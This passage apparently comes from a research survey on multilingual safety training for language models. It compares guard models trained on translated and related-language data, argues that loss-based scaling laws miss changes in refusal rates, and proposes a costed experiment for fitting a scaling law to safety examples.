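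Bansal and Mishra also compared guard models trained on the target language with ones trained on Hindi. For Assamese, the Assamese-trained model scored 84.7 and the Hindi-trained model 83.9. For Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher, at 86.1 against 85.6. Across 15 languages of the same group, the Hindi-trained model averaged 85.6 and the Sindhi-trained model only 78.0. For a guard model built on XLM-R, examples in a large related language therefore seem about as useful as examples in the language itself, and more useful if the guard has to cover several languages.

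All of these tests used machine translations of English requests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test with local safety judgments, the larger version of CREST scored 56.8, compared with 76.6 for a rival model. Translated examples may teach a guard model to recognise harmful requests translated from English without preparing it for local kinds of harm.

More examples do not always help much. PolyGuard, another guard model, comes from a project with 1.9 million training examples in 17 languages. Its half-billion-parameter version averaged 87.1 on English and mixed-language tests, while CREST scored 87.3 with about a fifth as many examples. A PolyGuard version with 2.5 billion parameters scored 89.2.

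Some developers translate each message into English and check it with an English guard model instead of using a multilingual one. In a study of toxic language that Lemofouet and colleagues summarise, translation worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. This approach requires no safety examples in the language, but it needs a good translation system.

### Do pretraining laws carry over to safety data?

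The scaling laws in earlier sections predict loss, and loss is a poor measure of refusals. Whether an answer is safe often depends on its first few tokens, while the loss averages over all of them. Suppose a refusal is 200 tokens long and the first token decides whether the model refuses. If training raises the probability of that token from 50% to 99%, the average loss on the refusal falls by only

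$$\frac{\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.50}{200} \approx 0.003$$

but the unsafe-answer rate drops from 50% to 1%. A scaling law accurate to within 1% of the loss would miss this change entirely. Qin and colleagues introduced their weights for this reason, to stop the unimportant tokens from drowning out the few that matter. The weights cut Llama's average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

It is also unclear what to count. A pretraining law counts tokens, and repeated tokens have a known discount. MSafeTemp's 1.32 million possible variants all come from 2,000 requests, and two variants of the same request teach a model less than two unrelated requests would. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers:

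$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of variants, $m$ is the number per request (15 in each of 44 languages, or 660), and $\rho$ is the similarity between variants of the same request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Similarity, $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent examples |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 174,000 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 |

The formula applies to estimating averages, so it is only a rough analogy for training. Still, it suggests that the useful size of such a dataset could be from thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and nobody has measured the similarity that would narrow this range.

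The Chinchilla law always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, but a larger model may not always give safer answers. In the RefusEU experiments, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters cut the unsafe-answer rate in the smaller languages from 6.0% to 0.8% when the examples covered all twelve languages, but raised it from 3.3% to 9.1% when the examples were only in English. If that difference is real, a law for safety data would need a term for how model size and the languages of the examples interact.

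Such a law would also have to include how well the model already handles the language. Llama and Qwen were trained on the same safety questions and have nearly the same number of parameters, but their Swahili failure rates after training were 4% and 68%. No formula based only on the number of safety examples and the model's size could predict both. ATLAS and the M³ law predict a model's loss in a language from the text available, and that loss could serve as one input.

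None of the safety studies discussed here fits a formula for how the number of examples affects safety, in one language or in several. The closest is Longpre and colleagues' formula for when training from scratch overtakes further training of a multilingual model, but it concerns plain text and does not cover refusals. Fitting a formula to the safety studies' results would also be hard, because they rarely change the number of examples on its own. The RefusEU comparisons change the number and the languages together, and the Hindi comparison changes the number and the quality.

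### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether safety data follows a scaling law, researchers would have to vary the number of safety examples, the amount of pretraining text in the language and the size of the model in the same experiment. The best language for this would be one with plenty of text, such as German, because researchers could artificially restrict the amount they use, as Sedova and colleagues did. Comparing Swahili with German would confuse the effect of scarce text with the effects of every other difference between the two languages.

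A modest version could use these settings:

- Model size: 500 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.
- German pretraining text: 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with English making up the rest of a 100-billion-token run.
- Safety examples in German: none, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each written from a different request, alongside 10,000 in English. A fifth set would have 1,000 German examples and no English ones.

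The first two settings require 12 pretrained models. At $6ND$ operations per model and $10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, pretraining would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost $140,000 at $2 an hour. Every model would then get the same general instruction training, and a separate copy would be trained on each of the five safety sets, making 60 finished models.

The researchers would test each model on harmless requests and on harmful ones, both translated and local, and report invalid answers separately. Each model would get 1,140 harmful requests, enough to tell a rate of 2% from one of 4%, so people would have to grade 68,400 answers in total. At the grading speed and daily pay assumed earlier, three graders per answer would cost about $154,000, slightly more than the computation. Repeating some of the training runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

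One formula to test borrows the idea of effective data from ATLAS:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\ln\big(1 + S_{\text{target}} + \tau\, S_{\text{en}}\big)$$

$p$ is the unsafe-answer rate, and the left-hand side keeps it between 0 and 1, unlike a simple power law. $S_{\text{target}}$ and $S_{\text{en}}$ are the numbers of safety examples in the target language and in English. The weight $\tau$ is how many target-language examples one English example is worth, and $b$ is how quickly extra examples reduce unsafe answers. The researchers would fit $a$, $b$ and $\tau$ separately for each of the 12 pretrained models and see how they change with the amount of text and model size.

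If $\tau$ fell as German text became scarcer while $b$ stayed the same, English examples would become less useful in low-resource languages, and developers should pay for examples in the languages themselves. If $b$ also fell towards zero, safety examples in any language would do little until the model had more text to learn from.
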